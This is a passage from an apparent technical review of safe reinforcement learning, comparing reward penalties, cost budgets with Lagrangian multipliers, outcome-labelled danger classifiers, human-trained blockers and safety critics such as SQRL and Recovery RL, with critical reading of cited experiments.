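Large penalties can also slow learning or stop it. An agent that receives a huge penalty early on may avoid the whole surrounding region, including the route to the goal. *CSPO* (2026) notes that large coefficients can increase gradient noise and make policies too conservative. Thomas and colleagues found that a larger C gave fewer failures but slower progress on the task. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) reports the same pattern after increasing the weight on a separate cost.

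In one experiment, agents trained with a large penalty for failure did worse than agents trained with none. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) trained a group of agents to collect data and then move to assigned end positions. They took 105.79 steps on average with a large penalty for unsuccessful runs, 27.84 with no penalty, and 18.08 with a penalty that the algorithm adjusted during training. Each average covers 30 trials, from 10 random seeds and three sets of training parameters. The failure was an unfinished task rather than an accident, but the learning problem is the same.

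A safe size for the penalty also varies from task to task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. The largest weight up to which the agent kept at least 75% of its unpenalised return was 1 in a simple navigation task, 10 in two other environments and 30 in the remaining two. Erring on the large side, as the theorem suggests, is therefore risky for an agent that still has to learn.

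### A safe policy without a readable danger score

Even if the penalty keeps the agent from ever failing, an operator may still want to use the value function to detect danger, for example to decide when a fallback should take over from another policy. The theorem guarantees much less for this use, because once the penalty exceeds p*, the values of safe states don't depend on it. A low value inside the kernel may only mean that the state is far from the goal, and a state with a high value may still be close to the kernel's edge.

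A threshold can still separate safe states from doomed ones, but it has to be found. In the satellite example where the reward penalizes speed and thruster use, the right threshold lay between −4.54 and −4.53. The obvious choice of zero would have labelled many safe states unsafe. A larger penalty for unsafe states widens the gap by lowering the values of doomed states. It doesn't move the upper end of the gap, which is set by the lowest-valued safe state and shifts whenever the task reward changes.

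Massiani and colleagues show that the threshold is easy to choose if the task reward is zero everywhere. Any positive penalty then gives every safe state a value of exactly zero and every doomed state a negative value. But a value function trained only on the penalty is a separate safety estimator, so a single objective no longer covers both the task and safety. Discounting can still bring the values of doomed states close to zero. With a penalty of 1, the satellite's least negative doomed states had a value of about −0.005, so an error of 0.01 in the network's output could make them look safe.

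### Putting the cost under a budget

The main alternative keeps safety out of the reward. A constrained Markov decision process has a second signal, the cost, which is typically 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. The agent solves

maximise the expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the budget. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this form because a designer can't work out in advance which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. A budget states the requirement directly.

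Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar case for deep learning in general. In one example they cite, finding the coefficient that made a network sparse enough took seven complete training runs. They also worry about accountability, because lowering a penalty coefficient looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see when a developer relaxes a stated limit. A language model that should never give unsafe answers may end up giving a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful.

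The usual way to enforce a budget is the Lagrangian method, which is closer to a penalty than its name suggests. The agent maximises return minus λ times cost, and after each batch of experience the algorithm updates the multiplier:

λ ← the larger of 0 and λ + η × (measured cost − d)

Here η is a step size. λ rises when the agent exceeds the budget and falls when it stays under. With η set to zero, this is an ordinary fixed penalty. The method automates the search for the penalty, but the agent is still indifferent at the break-even point. In the two-route example, λ would hover around 901 while the agent switched between always taking the risky route and never taking it. The average over training might meet the budget even though the final policy did not.

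A budget on expected cost can also hide a rare severe failure. Suppose brushing against a vase costs 1, hitting a person costs 1,000, and the budget is 25 per episode. One robot brushes against 25 vases in every episode. Another touches no vases but hits a person once every 40 episodes on average. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both meet the constraint equally well. If every unsafe contact cost 1, a robot could hit one person per episode and use only a twenty-fifth of its budget.

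Another problem with using the multiplier for the second robot is that λ falls after every batch of episodes without an accident, which slightly reduces the penalty for taking the risk. With 30 episodes per batch, about 47% of batches contain no accident. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a study of heating and cooling control, points out that such a multiplier limits only the average violation, not the violation at each step.

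Designers can write stricter constraints. Ray and colleagues list limits on the probability of a high total cost, on the average cost of the worst episodes, and on the cost in each state separately. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses per-state limits and learns a separate multiplier for each state, so that good behaviour in one state can't offset danger in another. It also raises a penalty factor while violations persist, up to a cap that keeps the gradients from exploding. All these constraints require estimating something rarer or more local than average cost, so they need more informative data.

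### What the Safety Gym results compare

Massiani and colleagues support their theorem with a benchmark result from Ray and colleagues. They write that penalty methods found safe and useful controllers on Safety Gym and outperformed constrained algorithms such as Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). But the methods Ray and colleagues tested did not use fixed penalties, so the result is not strong practical evidence for the single objective.

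In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* benchmark (2019), simulated robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Ray and colleagues trained agents in 18 environments with a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms, ignored unsafe steps. Their Lagrangian versions adjusted a penalty multiplier to meet the budget. CPO calculates a new penalty coefficient at every update from an approximation of how the next policy will change the number of unsafe steps. The figures below are averages, scaled so that PPO scores 1, and excess cost counts only the unsafe steps above the budget.

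| Method | Return | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |

The "penalty methods" are therefore the two Lagrangian ones, which had a separate cost signal and an explicit budget. Ray and colleagues never tested a fixed penalty. They found that the Lagrangian methods enforced the budget better than CPO did, which they attribute to approximation errors in CPO. The Lagrangian agents were safer than PPO but earned only between a quarter and a third of its return, and almost nothing on the four-legged robot. Ray and colleagues ran three random seeds per environment and tuned the algorithms by hand, so small differences mean little.

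Nangue Tasse and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison because their harder navigation task is a modified Safety Gym environment. On that task, the estimated penalty clearly beat both TRPO with a multiplier and CPO. However, they had changed the task so that the first collision ended the episode, and they set the budget to zero, the best value they found for the constrained methods. In this setup, CPO had a lower total cost than TRPO with a multiplier. They describe this as consistent with the original benchmark, but Ray and colleagues found the opposite order. The ranking of the methods evidently depends on the environment and the budget, and neither experiment compared a well-chosen fixed penalty with a well-tuned constraint when failures were as rare as one in 10,000 steps.

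## Classifying danger from labelled outcomes

Penalties and budgets both make the agent learn from a sum of future signals. A classifier avoids this sum because the engineer waits for each episode to end, labels its states according to what happened, and trains an ordinary supervised model to predict those labels.

### Labelling backwards from a failure

In the plainest version, the engineer labels the last k states before a failure 1, for dangerous, and all earlier states 0, for safe. States in a run that stopped without a failure also get 0, apart from the last k, because nobody knows what would have followed them. For each state the model produces a number q between 0 and 1. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is −log q when the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) when it is 0. If a share p of the visits to a state led to failure within k steps, the average loss there is

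−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = p. Given enough data, the model therefore learns the failure probability over the next k steps, under whatever policy produced the data.

The targets are always 0 or 1, so the network never has to fit a value like −10,000. One failure also gives all k preceding states a dangerous label at once, whereas bootstrapping passes the effect of a failure back one step per update. But failures remain just as rare, and the k dangerous labels from each one describe the same event.

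### Intrinsic fear

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning’s Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, used such a classifier against forgetting. They worked with deep Q-networks (DQNs), agents that learn a Q-function with a neural network, and found that these agents kept returning to catastrophes for as long as they kept learning. Their remedy adds a second network, the fear model F, and runs as follows:

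1. The agent stores every transition in its ordinary memory.
2. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the last k states go into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. Lipton and colleagues call k the fear radius.
3. After each step, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from each buffer, with labels 1 and 0.
4. The Q-network trains towards its usual target minus λF(s′), where s′ is the next state and λ sets the strength of the fear. If s′ is itself a catastrophe, the target is r − λ.

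The danger buffer can keep every catastrophe because catastrophes are rare. Training batches split evenly between dangerous and safe examples make danger look far more common than it is, so F's output needs correcting before it can be read as a probability.

Intrinsic fear is still a penalty, but the classifier spreads it over the states before the catastrophe, so the agent receives it earlier and more often. This helps only if the state indicates danger. In the two-route example it doesn't, so only the λ applied at the failure itself distinguishes the routes, as an ordinary penalty would.

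Subtracting fear changes the objective, which could cost the agent some return. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. Lipton and colleagues prove that

average reward of the fearful agent ≥ best possible average reward − λε

The fear penalty lowers the original best policy's score by at most λε, so the policy that is best under the new objective must score at least that well. Removing the penalty can only raise its score. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the agent therefore earns at most 0.005 less per step than the original best policy. With λ = 40, which Lipton and colleagues used in one experiment, the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 2.5%, because λε is then as large as the whole range of the reward. The bound also doesn't limit the number of catastrophes.

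A second theorem shows that the loss caused by the fear model's mistakes shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of labels. The proof measures those mistakes on the states that the final policy visits, but in practice the labels come from many earlier policies and the agent rebalances them, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks.

The experiments began with a toy problem called Adventure Seeker, in which a player on a hill gets more reward the higher it stands and dies if it walks off either end. An ordinary DQN learned to stay on the hill, but then began always moving right and walked off the edge. With a fear radius of 5, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a radius of 5 gave erratic results. In the bad runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five moves before the pole fell,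 too late to prevent the fall. Lipton and colleagues raised the radius to 20, and the agents with intrinsic fear then far outperformed ordinary ones.

They also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. It earned more reward in all three games and reduced catastrophes in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agents died about as often as without it. In Freeway, the ordinary DQN earned no reward in a few thousand episodes, while the one with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. That gain probably came more from the extra learning signal than from greater safety.

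Lipton and colleagues ran a control that bears on whether the classifier does better merely because it trains on more balanced data. They had an ordinary DQN replay catastrophic states more often, and its performance did not improve. They concluded that the danger zone itself was necessary. However, the control replayed the catastrophes without the states leading up to them, so it doesn't fully separate the effect of the labels from that of the sampling.

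### Labels from a human who steps in

An agent that learns from outcomes has to fail before it has any examples labelled dangerous. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, got their labels from a person instead. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a human watched every frame of an Atari game, blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe, and substituted a safe one. A neural network called the Blocker then learned from these decisions to predict whether the human would have blocked a given action in a given state. The researchers set its threshold low enough to miss as few catastrophes as possible, and the Blocker permanently replaced the human.

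| Game | Catastrophe | With the Blocker in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | 1 per 10,000 frames, against 1 per 200 without oversight |

Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In Pong, the human labelled about 20,000 observations, and only 120 of them were catastrophes. These labels were enough to train a Blocker that also worked perfectly on other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

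Road Runner was harder because the agent could die in more varied ways and could score more by dying. Dying at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of level 1, where points are easier to earn than on level 2. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed, a position unlike those in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. At that rate, 16 million frames would still contain about 1,600 deaths.

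Saunders and colleagues also tested a penalty without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the highest return the agent could earn, so the agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. The agents still caused them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Even in an agent that had mastered the game, the probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. Catastrophic actions stopped completely only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action. This is good evidence for blocking actions with a classifier that no longer changes. It is weaker evidence for using a classifier in particular, because a value function with fixed weights could also have blocked actions.

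Human labels get expensive as the agent improves. The cost is

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the labelling time for 120 catastrophic examples was a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per catastrophic attempt. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, catastrophic attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In Space Invaders, the agent responded to blocking by staying at the left of the screen, away from the other barriers. Labelling examples would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes in the middle and on the right.

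Saunders and colleagues also chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. This let the human judge each action by itself, without a cut-off k or guessing which earlier decision caused the catastrophe. Losing a point in Pong would have been a much harder case, since the critical error can come hundreds of frames earlier.

Later methods for training robots use human interventions differently. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward and another that stores the human's corrections as examples to learn from. Both still need an operator to watch the robot. *UniIntervene++* uses a second learning agent for that job.

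### Will the next H steps stay safe?

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, returned to labels from outcomes, this time for a four-legged robot in simulation. A bad foothold may not topple a robot until several steps later. Their safety critic therefore predicts whether the robot will get through the next H steps without a fall. If h is the critic's score and σ(h) turns it into a number between 0 and 1, the main part of the loss is

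−log σ(h) for a state followed by H safe steps

−0.95ⁿ × log(1 − σ(h)) for a state that led to a fall n steps later

The factor 0.95ⁿ gives less weight to distant falls, whose link to the present state is less certain, but it also makes the score underestimate the chance of falling. If half the visits to a state end in a fall 25 steps later, each of those falls has a weight of 0.28, and the loss is lowest when the predicted chance of falling is 22% instead of 50%. Two other choices raise the score. Examples from a separate buffer of unsafe states make up 80% of each training batch, and the final score averages the more pessimistic members of a group of five critics, so it is a cautious score and not a calibrated probability.

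Two more terms in the loss discourage sudden changes in the score, because the score is used to correct the robot's actions as well as to detect danger. If an action would make the predicted safety drop too fast, a filter changes it by the smallest amount that prevents this. Ju and colleagues trained on flat ground, then tested on flat and uneven terrain with random errors in the robot's actions and stronger pushes than in training. The filtered robot completed more runs than an unfiltered one, which collapsed quickly under action errors. It also did better overall than a robot with a learned filter that constrains only the next step.

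They compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. One step was too short, and at 50 steps the critic was harder to train and often too conservative, which lowered return and sometimes the success rate. They recommend 25 steps, or half a second, but their list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it is unclear which produced the main results.

They also compared the critic with one trained using the labelling scheme from SafeFall, an earlier method for humanoid robots. That scheme labels the first two-thirds of a run safe, the last tenth of a second unsafe, and the stretch between ambiguous. On flat ground under pushes, the new critic warned of a fall 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for the SafeFall scheme. It missed fewer unsafe episodes (8% against 17%) but raised more false alarms (7% against 2%). The reported accuracy of about 62% for both is hard to reconcile with these error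 rates, which imply at least 80%, so the warning times are probably the more useful comparison.

### Choosing which steps to call dangerous

Cart-Pole and the four-legged robot show that the cut-off k can be too short or too long. If k is shorter than the time between failure becoming unavoidable and failure occurring, every state labelled dangerous is already beyond rescue, and even a perfect classifier would warn too late. If k is too long, many of the states labelled dangerous were safe. The right length depends on how quickly the system can recover, which the engineer may not know in advance and which may differ between kinds of failure.

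In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared four labelling schemes on robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A small network predicted failure from the controller's internal activations. In failed runs, the dangerous label covered every step before the failure, a fixed window before it, that window plus everything afterwards, or the whole run. The researchers scored each scheme by the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%.

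Labelling every step before the failure worked best, or about as well as anything else, in nearly every setting. On the larger of two simulated benchmarks, the alternatives scored 24% to 50% lower on average, and labelling the steps after the failure as dangerous lowered the score most. On the smaller benchmark, the differences were between 1% and 14%. The likely explanation is that steps after a failure teach the network what a failed run looks like, which doesn't help it predict a failure.

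In the comparison by Podolinsky and colleagues, labelling normal early steps as dangerous did less damage than cutting them off with a fixed window. This qualifies a common objection to giving every step of a failed run the same label. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) criticises detectors that do this, because many of those steps were normal.

Labelling the whole lead-up to a failure trains the detector to predict whether the run will fail, rather than whether the current state is dangerous. *SAFE* (2025) reports that a detector trained on whole-run labels could predict 40% of one controller's failures after the first time step. Nothing has gone wrong by then, so the detector is presumably responding to how hard the task looks. An operator could use this prediction as an alarm, but a filter could do little with it because there is no particular action to block.

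Even the time of a failure can be a matter of judgment, as when a robot freezes and later recovers, or repeatedly misses its grasp until time runs out. In such cases, the *SAFE* annotators marked the failure a few seconds after the robot got stuck or after several failed attempts. Podolinsky and colleagues tested how much this matters by moving every failure time one or two seconds later. The ranking of methods on their larger benchmark stayed the same, but on a real robot, where their method led by less than a point, a one-second shift put a competitor ahead.

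### When a safe state takes the blame

Outcome labels depend on the policy, so if k is long enough, an empty motorway can be labelled dangerous because a novice driver crashes ten seconds later. Filters cause the opposite error. Ju and colleagues collect data with the filter switched on, so a state from which the filter always rescues the robot is labelled safe. The critic may then score that state as safe, which makes the filter less likely to intervene. Keeping old failures in a separate buffer limits this drift.

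*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) shows why one can't infer mistakes from outcomes. A run may contain an error and still succeed because a later step makes up for it, and another may fail without any single decisive mistake.

Asking someone to find the mistake doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) measured how often agents succeeded when restarted from different points in 47 recorded runs. Judges had marked what they considered the first mistake in each run. Of the 95 marked steps tested closely, 64 caused no drop in the measured chance of success, and only 4 caused a drop of 0.2 or more. Restarting from each step gives a far better label than the final outcome, but it took 15,576 continuations, about 331 per run, and is possible only where the engineer can restore an earlier state.

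Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, worked out mathematically when blame falls on the wrong states. In their setting an evaluator looks at a stretch of behaviour and marks it unsafe if any state in it was unsafe. The probability that a stretch is safe is then the product of the probabilities for its states:

P(stretch safe) = p(s₁) × p(s₂) × … × p(sₙ)

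Training on this product directly is unstable. Over 1,000 steps, even states that are each 99% likely to be safe give a product of about 0.00004. Chirra and colleagues instead give every state the label of its stretch and train an ordinary classifier, whose best possible answer is

p(s) = (times s appears in safe stretches) / (times s appears in any stretch)

A state counts as unsafe if p(s) is below one half. An unsafe state can appear only in unsafe stretches, so the classifier labels it correctly. A safe state is mislabelled if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones. For example, if 60% of episodes contain a violation and the evaluator labels whole episodes, the starting state counts as unsafe even though no violation has happened there. With enough data, the classifier's only errors are safe states labelled unsafe, so a policy that meets its cost limit under the learned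 labels also meets the true limit. These errors make the policy too cautious, and they are guaranteed to disappear only when the evaluator labels single states.

In seven of 11 simulated tasks, the method earned at least about 80% of the return of an agent that knew the true costs. In one task, where a simulated car drives in circles, it earned only 65% as much, and loosening the cost limit to offset the excess caution improved the result. Labels for whole episodes were enough in seven tasks, but the evaluator had to label every state in the four with small obstacles. It also had to label every state in separate driving tests, because the untrained policy was so unsafe that every long stretch would have been marked unsafe. The evaluator was a program with access to the true costs, so the tests don't show how well the method works when human evaluators make mistakes.

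### What yes-or-no labels can guarantee

A yes-or-no label doesn't measure how close the agent came to danger. Suppose a robot moving along a line learns that position 2 is safe and position 8 is not, and knows that a single boundary separates safe positions from unsafe ones. The boundary could be anywhere between 2 and 8. Suppose instead that the robot measures a clearance of 4 at position 0 and 3 at position 2, and knows that clearance falls at a steady rate. It can then work out that clearance reaches zero at position 8 without going near it.

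Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, use a similar comparison to explain why yes-or-no labels don't extend easily beyond the states the agent has seen. Their algorithm, SABRE, nevertheless guarantees that the agent never takes an unsafe action, even during training. It starts with a set of candidate rules for which actions are safe in which states, and discards any rule that contradicts a label. The agent follows only policies that are safe under every remaining rule. Among these, it chooses policies that lead to states where the rules give conflicting answers, and between episodes it asks an expert about those states. Each answer eliminates more rules and lets the agent explore further. At the end, the agent maximises the task reward using only policies it knows to be safe.

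The guarantee depends on where the labels come from. SABRE's expert can label an action that the agent has never taken, so the agent can learn that driving off a staircase is unsafe without doing it. A classifier trained on outcomes can learn this only if its data include a robot falling.

SABRE also needs few labels. If H is the length of an episode and ε is the return the designer will give up, the number of labels grows roughly with H² × log(1/ε), while the number of episodes grows at least as fast as H⁴/ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes about three times as many labels but at least a hundred times as many episodes. In a small test with five-step episodes, SABRE matched the return of an ordinary learner after 7,000 episodes, took no unsafe actions, and requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered.

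The assumptions are demanding. The true rule must be among the candidates, and the expert must never make a mistake, because one wrong label would eliminate the true rule. The Road Runner labels would not have met this requirement. The agent also needs a policy known to be safe from every state. A cleaning robot, for example, could stand still.

Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object that many systems have no such policy, because they can reach a state where no action is safe, even if an evaluator would have approved each action that led there. They therefore require that, with high probability, every action from now until the end of the episode is safe.

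The method assumes that the chance of an action being safe depends on a weighted sum of known features, and that those features change gradually from one state to the next. It also assumes a known cautious policy, such as driving slowly, that limits how far the system can move in one step. The agent can then calculate how much its safety could worsen over the remaining steps and avoid actions that might leave it with no safe options. The assumptions about gradual change let the agent estimate how close it is to danger, which the yes-or-no labels alone don't show.

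## Failure probability as a value function

Outcome labels and bootstrapping can both estimate the failure probability. Suppose the agent receives a signal of 1 when it fails, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. The undiscounted return, which is the sum of these signals, is then 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is the failure probability.

### The first-failure recursion

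Let I(s) be 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise. In a failure state, the failure probability F is 1. From any other state, the system first moves to a next state s′, and its chance of failing is the chance from s′, averaged over the possible next states. Both cases fit in one equation:

F(s) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × expected value of F(s′)

This is a Bellman equation with a discount factor of 1. The factor 1 − I(s) stops the count at the first failure. Without it, the equation describes a cost that keeps accumulating:

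C(s) = I(s) + expected value of C(s′)

C is the expected number of steps spent in failure states, so it can exceed 1. Suppose one robot touches a hazard for one step in every episode, while another touches it for ten steps in one episode out of ten. Both have a C of 1, but the failure probability F is 1 for the first robot and 0.1 for the second. F is the right measure if the harm is a fall that breaks the robot, while C is better if the harm is time spent in a hot room. C is never smaller than F, so limiting C to 0.05 also limits the failure probability to 5%.

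An outcome classifier learns how often the policy that collected the data failed. A safety critic trained by bootstrapping can also evaluate a different policy, because its target uses the action that policy would take at s′. But an error in the critic's estimate for s′ becomes an error in the training target for s.

### SQRL and the policy it evaluates

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to estimate the probability of future failure, using a method called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). They explain that supervised learning would be enough to label a single time step, but that the critic has to account for future steps. This is a good argument against one-step labels, but it doesn't rule out classification, since an engineer can also label states by whether a failure occurs within the next k steps.

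The critic Q(s, a) learns by minimising the squared error

( Q(s, a) − [ I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ_safe × Q̄(s′, a′) ] )²

Here Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, a′ is the next action, and γ_safe is a discount factor used only for risk. To choose an action, the agent samples several from its policy, discards those that score above a threshold ε, and picks among the rest. If none pass, it takes the one with the lowest score.

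The choice of a′ determines which policy's risk the critic estimates. Srinivasan and colleagues worried that data from early, reckless policies would make even careful actions look dangerous, because reckless actions came after them. In their theory, a′ therefore comes from the policy after the critic has filtered out risky actions. In their code, a′ comes from the unfiltered policy, because early in training the critic overestimated risk so much that it rejected most safe actions. The trained critic thus estimates the risk of an agent that stops filtering after the current action, which is probably higher than the risk of the agent that actually runs.

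SQRL first trains in a setting where failures are tolerable, then moves to a harder task and uses the critic to limit risk there. Srinivasan and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks:

- In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of the time while learning the new task.
- A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to speed up to 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as an ordinary learner with the same earlier training.
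- A robot hand had to turn a cube further than before. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but the ordinary learner performed the task better.

Researchers have since compared SQRL with methods that score the worst moment of a run instead.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the filtered policy keeps its discounted failure probability below ε. The proof assumes that the critic is perfect and that every transition into a failure state has a probability of either zero or more than ε. With their default ε of 0.1, the guarantee therefore doesn't cover dangers that are rare at every step, such as the risky route in the two-route example, where each step fails with probability 0.0001.

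### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains almost the same critic as SQRL but uses it differently. SQRL trains a single policy both to do the task and to keep its estimated risk low. Recovery RL has a task policy trained only to maximize reward and a recovery policy trained only to reduce the critic's score. When the task policy proposes an action that scores above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The critic evaluates the combination of the two, which is the policy that runs.

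The task policy gets no data on what its rejected actions would have done, so Thananjeyan and colleagues train it as if its own proposal had produced the outcome of the recovery action. The task policy then learns that proposing a dangerous action leads to a recovery manoeuvre, which usually brings little reward. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per constraint violation as the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times as many on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. Most of the competing methods used the same pretrained critic, so the comparison helps show how to use a danger score. A recovery policy that planned with a learned dynamics model did much better than a simpler one in the two tasks where a robot had to pick up a block without toppling others.

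One competing method had no separate critic to estimate failure probability and instead subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the penalty for each task, to values between 20 and 3,000, and included the method because it worked surprisingly well for something so simple. Recovery RL still beat it, but Recovery RL had learned from examples of violations before the task began, and the penalty method had not. Without that pretraining, Recovery RL performed much worse, so its advantage can't be credited to the separate critic alone.

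Failures in the pretraining data were also far from rare. For the navigation tasks, the researchers deliberately steered the agent into the nearest obstacle. Violations occurred in 363 of 20,000 transitions in one block-lifting task and in 3,466 of 20,000 in a maze task with camera images. Recovery RL still did well in the block-lifting task with only 1,000 pretraining transitions.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was in control when each violation happened. In that block-lifting task, it was in control for at least 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy failed to escape. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control for any of the violations, so the critic had failed to detect the danger and a better recovery policy would not have helped.

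### Overestimating the risk on purpose

A filter that picks actions with low estimated risk tends to pick those whose risk the critic has underestimated. To counter this, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, add a term to the critic's loss:

α × ( average score of recorded actions − average score of the current policy's actions )

Minimising this term raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would take and lowers it for actions already in the data. These effects largely cancel for familiar actions, so risk is overestimated mainly for actions that are likely under the current policy but have rarely been tried. The weight α sets the size of the overestimate.

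The agent resamples an action, up to 100 times, until the critic's score falls below a moving threshold:

ε = (1 − γ) × (χ − failure rate in the previous round of training)

Here χ is the highest acceptable failure probability per episode. With χ = 0.03 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.0003 after a round without failures. If more than 3% of the previous round's episodes failed, the threshold is negative, so no action can pass and the agent takes the one with the lowest score.

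Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each updated policy satisfies

failure probability ≤ χ + sampling error − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Δ is the average overestimate, δ limits how far the policy can move in one update, and ε_C is the largest change in risk at any state from following the new policy for one step. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400 × ε_C. The bound is therefore useful only if ε_C is tiny or the overestimate is large enough to cancel the term. Another difficulty is that the paper defines the bounded quantity as an undiscounted probability but uses discounted values in the proof.

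On five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. Failures still occurred when χ was zero, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training. An untrained critic has no failures to learn from, so its estimates can be too high or too low despite the theoretical guarantees.

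Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that this kind of conservatism "inflates or flattens the cost landscape". A policy that learns by following the critic's slope gets little guidance about which direction is safer if the critic rates everything as dangerous. Their alternative adds more conservatism where the critic is uncertain, and doubles it where the predicted cost is above average. They compared the slopes of three critics with the true slopes in a simulated driving task. The mean squared error was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for an ordinary one and 0.10 for theirs.

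However, the conservative critic had the lowest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, at 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary critic and 0.08 for the new one. A critic that steers a policy poorly can therefore still separate actions well with a threshold.

Bethell and colleagues write that conservative critics lower costs but hurt performance. Their task results also support this criticism less than the text suggests. Of the six tasks, the conservative critic had a higher average cost than the ordinary critic in four and a higher reward in four. The new method had a lower average cost than the conservative critic in five, but the differences were often small compared with the variation between runs.

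### Dead-ends in intensive care

SQRL and its relatives estimate the risk of a particular policy. To find doomed states, the critic has to assume the best possible choices from the next step onwards:

F*(s, a) = expected value of [ 1 if s′ is a failure state, otherwise the lowest F*(s′, a′) over all actions a′ ]

A state is doomed if F* is 1 for every action. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) calls such states dead-ends and looks for them in the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In this setting, a patient in a dead-end will die whatever treatment follows. Discounting is unnecessary because every stay ends in death or recovery.

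They trained one neural network to summarise each patient's history as a state and two more to estimate values. The first value network was trained with a reward of −1 for a death and 0 otherwise, so its output was minus the lowest achievable probability of death. The second was trained with a reward of +1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, so its output was the highest achievable probability of recovery. If both were exact, the two probabilities would sum to 1, so the second network can be used to check the first.

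The aim was to identify treatments to avoid, which is easier than finding the best treatment from a limited set of records. Fatemi and colleagues require that if a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with some probability, a policy should avoid it with at least that probability. They prove that a policy meets this requirement if

probability of choosing treatment a ≤ 1 − F*(s, a)

The rule can't always be satisfied. If there are only two treatments and each has an F* of 0.6, the policy may choose each with a probability of at most 0.4, so the two probabilities add up to at most 0.8, when they must add up to 1.

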